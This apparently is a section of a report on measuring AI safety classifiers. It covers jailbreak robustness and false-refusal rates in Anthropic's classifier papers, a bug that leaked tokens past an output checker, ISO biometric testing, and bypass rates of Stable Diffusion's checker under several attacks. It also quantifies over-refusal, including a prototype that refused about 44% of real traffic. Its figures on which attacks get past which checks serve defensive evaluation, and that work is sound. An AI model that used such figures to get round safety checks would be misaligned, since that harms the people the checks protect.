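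The table also doesn't measure how well the output checker works by itself. The output checker stopped about three quarters of the successful attacks that remained, but the input checker had already removed the easier ones.

Harm can also occur when every checker makes the right decision. In one case, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output checker had flagged the answer. This made it look as though an attacker had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. A test of the checker alone would have missed the error.

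The final step, usefulness to the attacker, varies from attack to attack. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two methods that disguise both the request and the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other, so both made the model less useful to an attacker.

### How one developer reports both sides

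Anthropic's two papers are useful examples because they report effects on ordinary traffic as well as results under attack. All the figures are the company's own. The 2025 paper also shows how easily a reader can combine the best results of different systems, because it describes three versions:

| Version | Effect on real traffic | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused about 44% | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts |
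| Improved version for the same kinds of weapons | False positive rate of about 1.74% | Lower attack success than the prototype on sampled prompts |
| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% without checkers |

The well-known result from thousands of hours of attacks is for a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, so nobody could have deployed it as a general chatbot. The improved versions were much more practical, but the attackers hadn't targeted them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results on the sampled prompts may therefore not be fully representative. The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to a net increase of about 19 refusals.

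The 2026 paper compares four systems. It measures robustness mainly by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attacker queries. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
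|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checkers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One checker that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate is the number of successful methods divided by the number of queries, and developing one method may take hundreds of queries. It therefore measures how hard it is to find a serious weakness, which is different from a bypass rate. Once somebody has a working method, most of their later requests could get through, even if the vulnerability rate is low.

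The counts are also small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a result at least as favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of improvement over the first. But the tests weren't identical, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades.

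Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who they are. No attacker in the paid programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of live traffic. The closest comparison is with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third. They also contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a nearly eightfold difference, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 0.38% is the increase in refusals on sampled conversations. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, and its main advantage over them is that it needs much less computation.

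The 0.05% is an upper limit on the false positive rate, since some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. That is at most 500 wrong blocks per million queries. Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a checker processes real requests but its decisions don't affect users. This is a good way to measure the effect on ordinary traffic before launch, because public test data can be misleading. They had set the single exchange checker to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

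### What biometric testing can teach

Fingerprint readers and face scanners have a similar problem, because they must accept genuine users and reject fakes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), international standard 30107-3, covers how to test such systems and report the results. It treats genuine users classified as attacks and attacks classified as genuine as separate errors, whose rates correspond to the false positive rate and the attacked bypass rate.

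The standard also calls for separate ratings of each type of attack. In an example from ISO/IEC, one system detects 90% of attacks overall but misses every attack of one of the ten types. Another detects 85% of attacks of each type. The first has the better average, but anyone who learns its weakness can defeat it every time. The first system would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using that type.

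On Stable Diffusion, SC-Pro-o lowers the built-in checker's average bypass rate over the three attacked sets from 49% to 32%, but it raises the rate on I2P, the set written by people, by about 6 points. An operator who saw only the average wouldn't know that human-written prompts had become more likely to pass.

According to the standard, error rates for one set of attacks may not apply to another, and a different laboratory may get different results. It adds that a non-zero error rate proves only that an attack can work, since a more skilled tester might succeed more often. The security of the whole system is outside the standard's scope, so a good result doesn't mean that the whole product is secure.

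The 2023 edition added a measure that, according to ID R&D, which sells biometric software, is essentially the sum of the false accept and false reject rates. For a safety checker, the equivalent sum is 1 minus Youden's J. For the built-in checker with SC-Pro, it is 18.67% plus 11.33%, or 30%. The sum makes it harder for developers to advertise security while hiding the inconvenience of false rejects, but it gives both errors equal weight and ignores the base rate. A report should therefore still give the two rates separately.

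### A completed report for one checker

The table below applies these principles to the built-in checker with SC-Pro. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. For the main sets, they count each of the 200 prompts once. The gaps matter as much as the figures because they show which questions can't be answered from this test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checker | Stable Diffusion v1.5's built-in checker with SC-Pro, random-direction variant, 16 pictures per request |
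| Tester | Park and colleagues, who developed SC-Pro |
| Policy | Block pictures too close to any of 17 unsafe concepts |
| Threshold | Chosen to keep the clean bypass rate above 85%, apparently on the same clean prompts |
| Clean inputs | 200 captions from LAION-COCO; the description of how they were selected is doubtful |
| Clean bypass rate | 88.67% (83.5% to 92.4%) |
| Altered harmless inputs | Not reported |
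| Unaltered harmful inputs | Not reported for the requests behind the automated attacks |
| SneakyPrompt, existing prompts | 18.67% (13.9% to 24.6%) |
| I2P, written by people | 12.33% (8.5% to 17.6%) |
| MMA-Diffusion, existing prompts | 2.83% (1.3% to 6.2%) |
| Adaptive attack | 59.80% of about 102 prompts (50% to 69%) |
| Attacker's effort | Seven days on one V100 processor to find 200 adaptive prompts |
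| Test for success | Any pass counts, whether or not the picture is harmful |
| Repeated attempts | Average of three runs; share of prompts that passed at least once not reported |
| Time per request | About 65 seconds on a V100 |
| Expected counts per million requests, if 0.1% are attacks like the SneakyPrompt set | 113,200 harmless requests blocked; 187 attacks passed |
| Harm through the whole system | Not measured |
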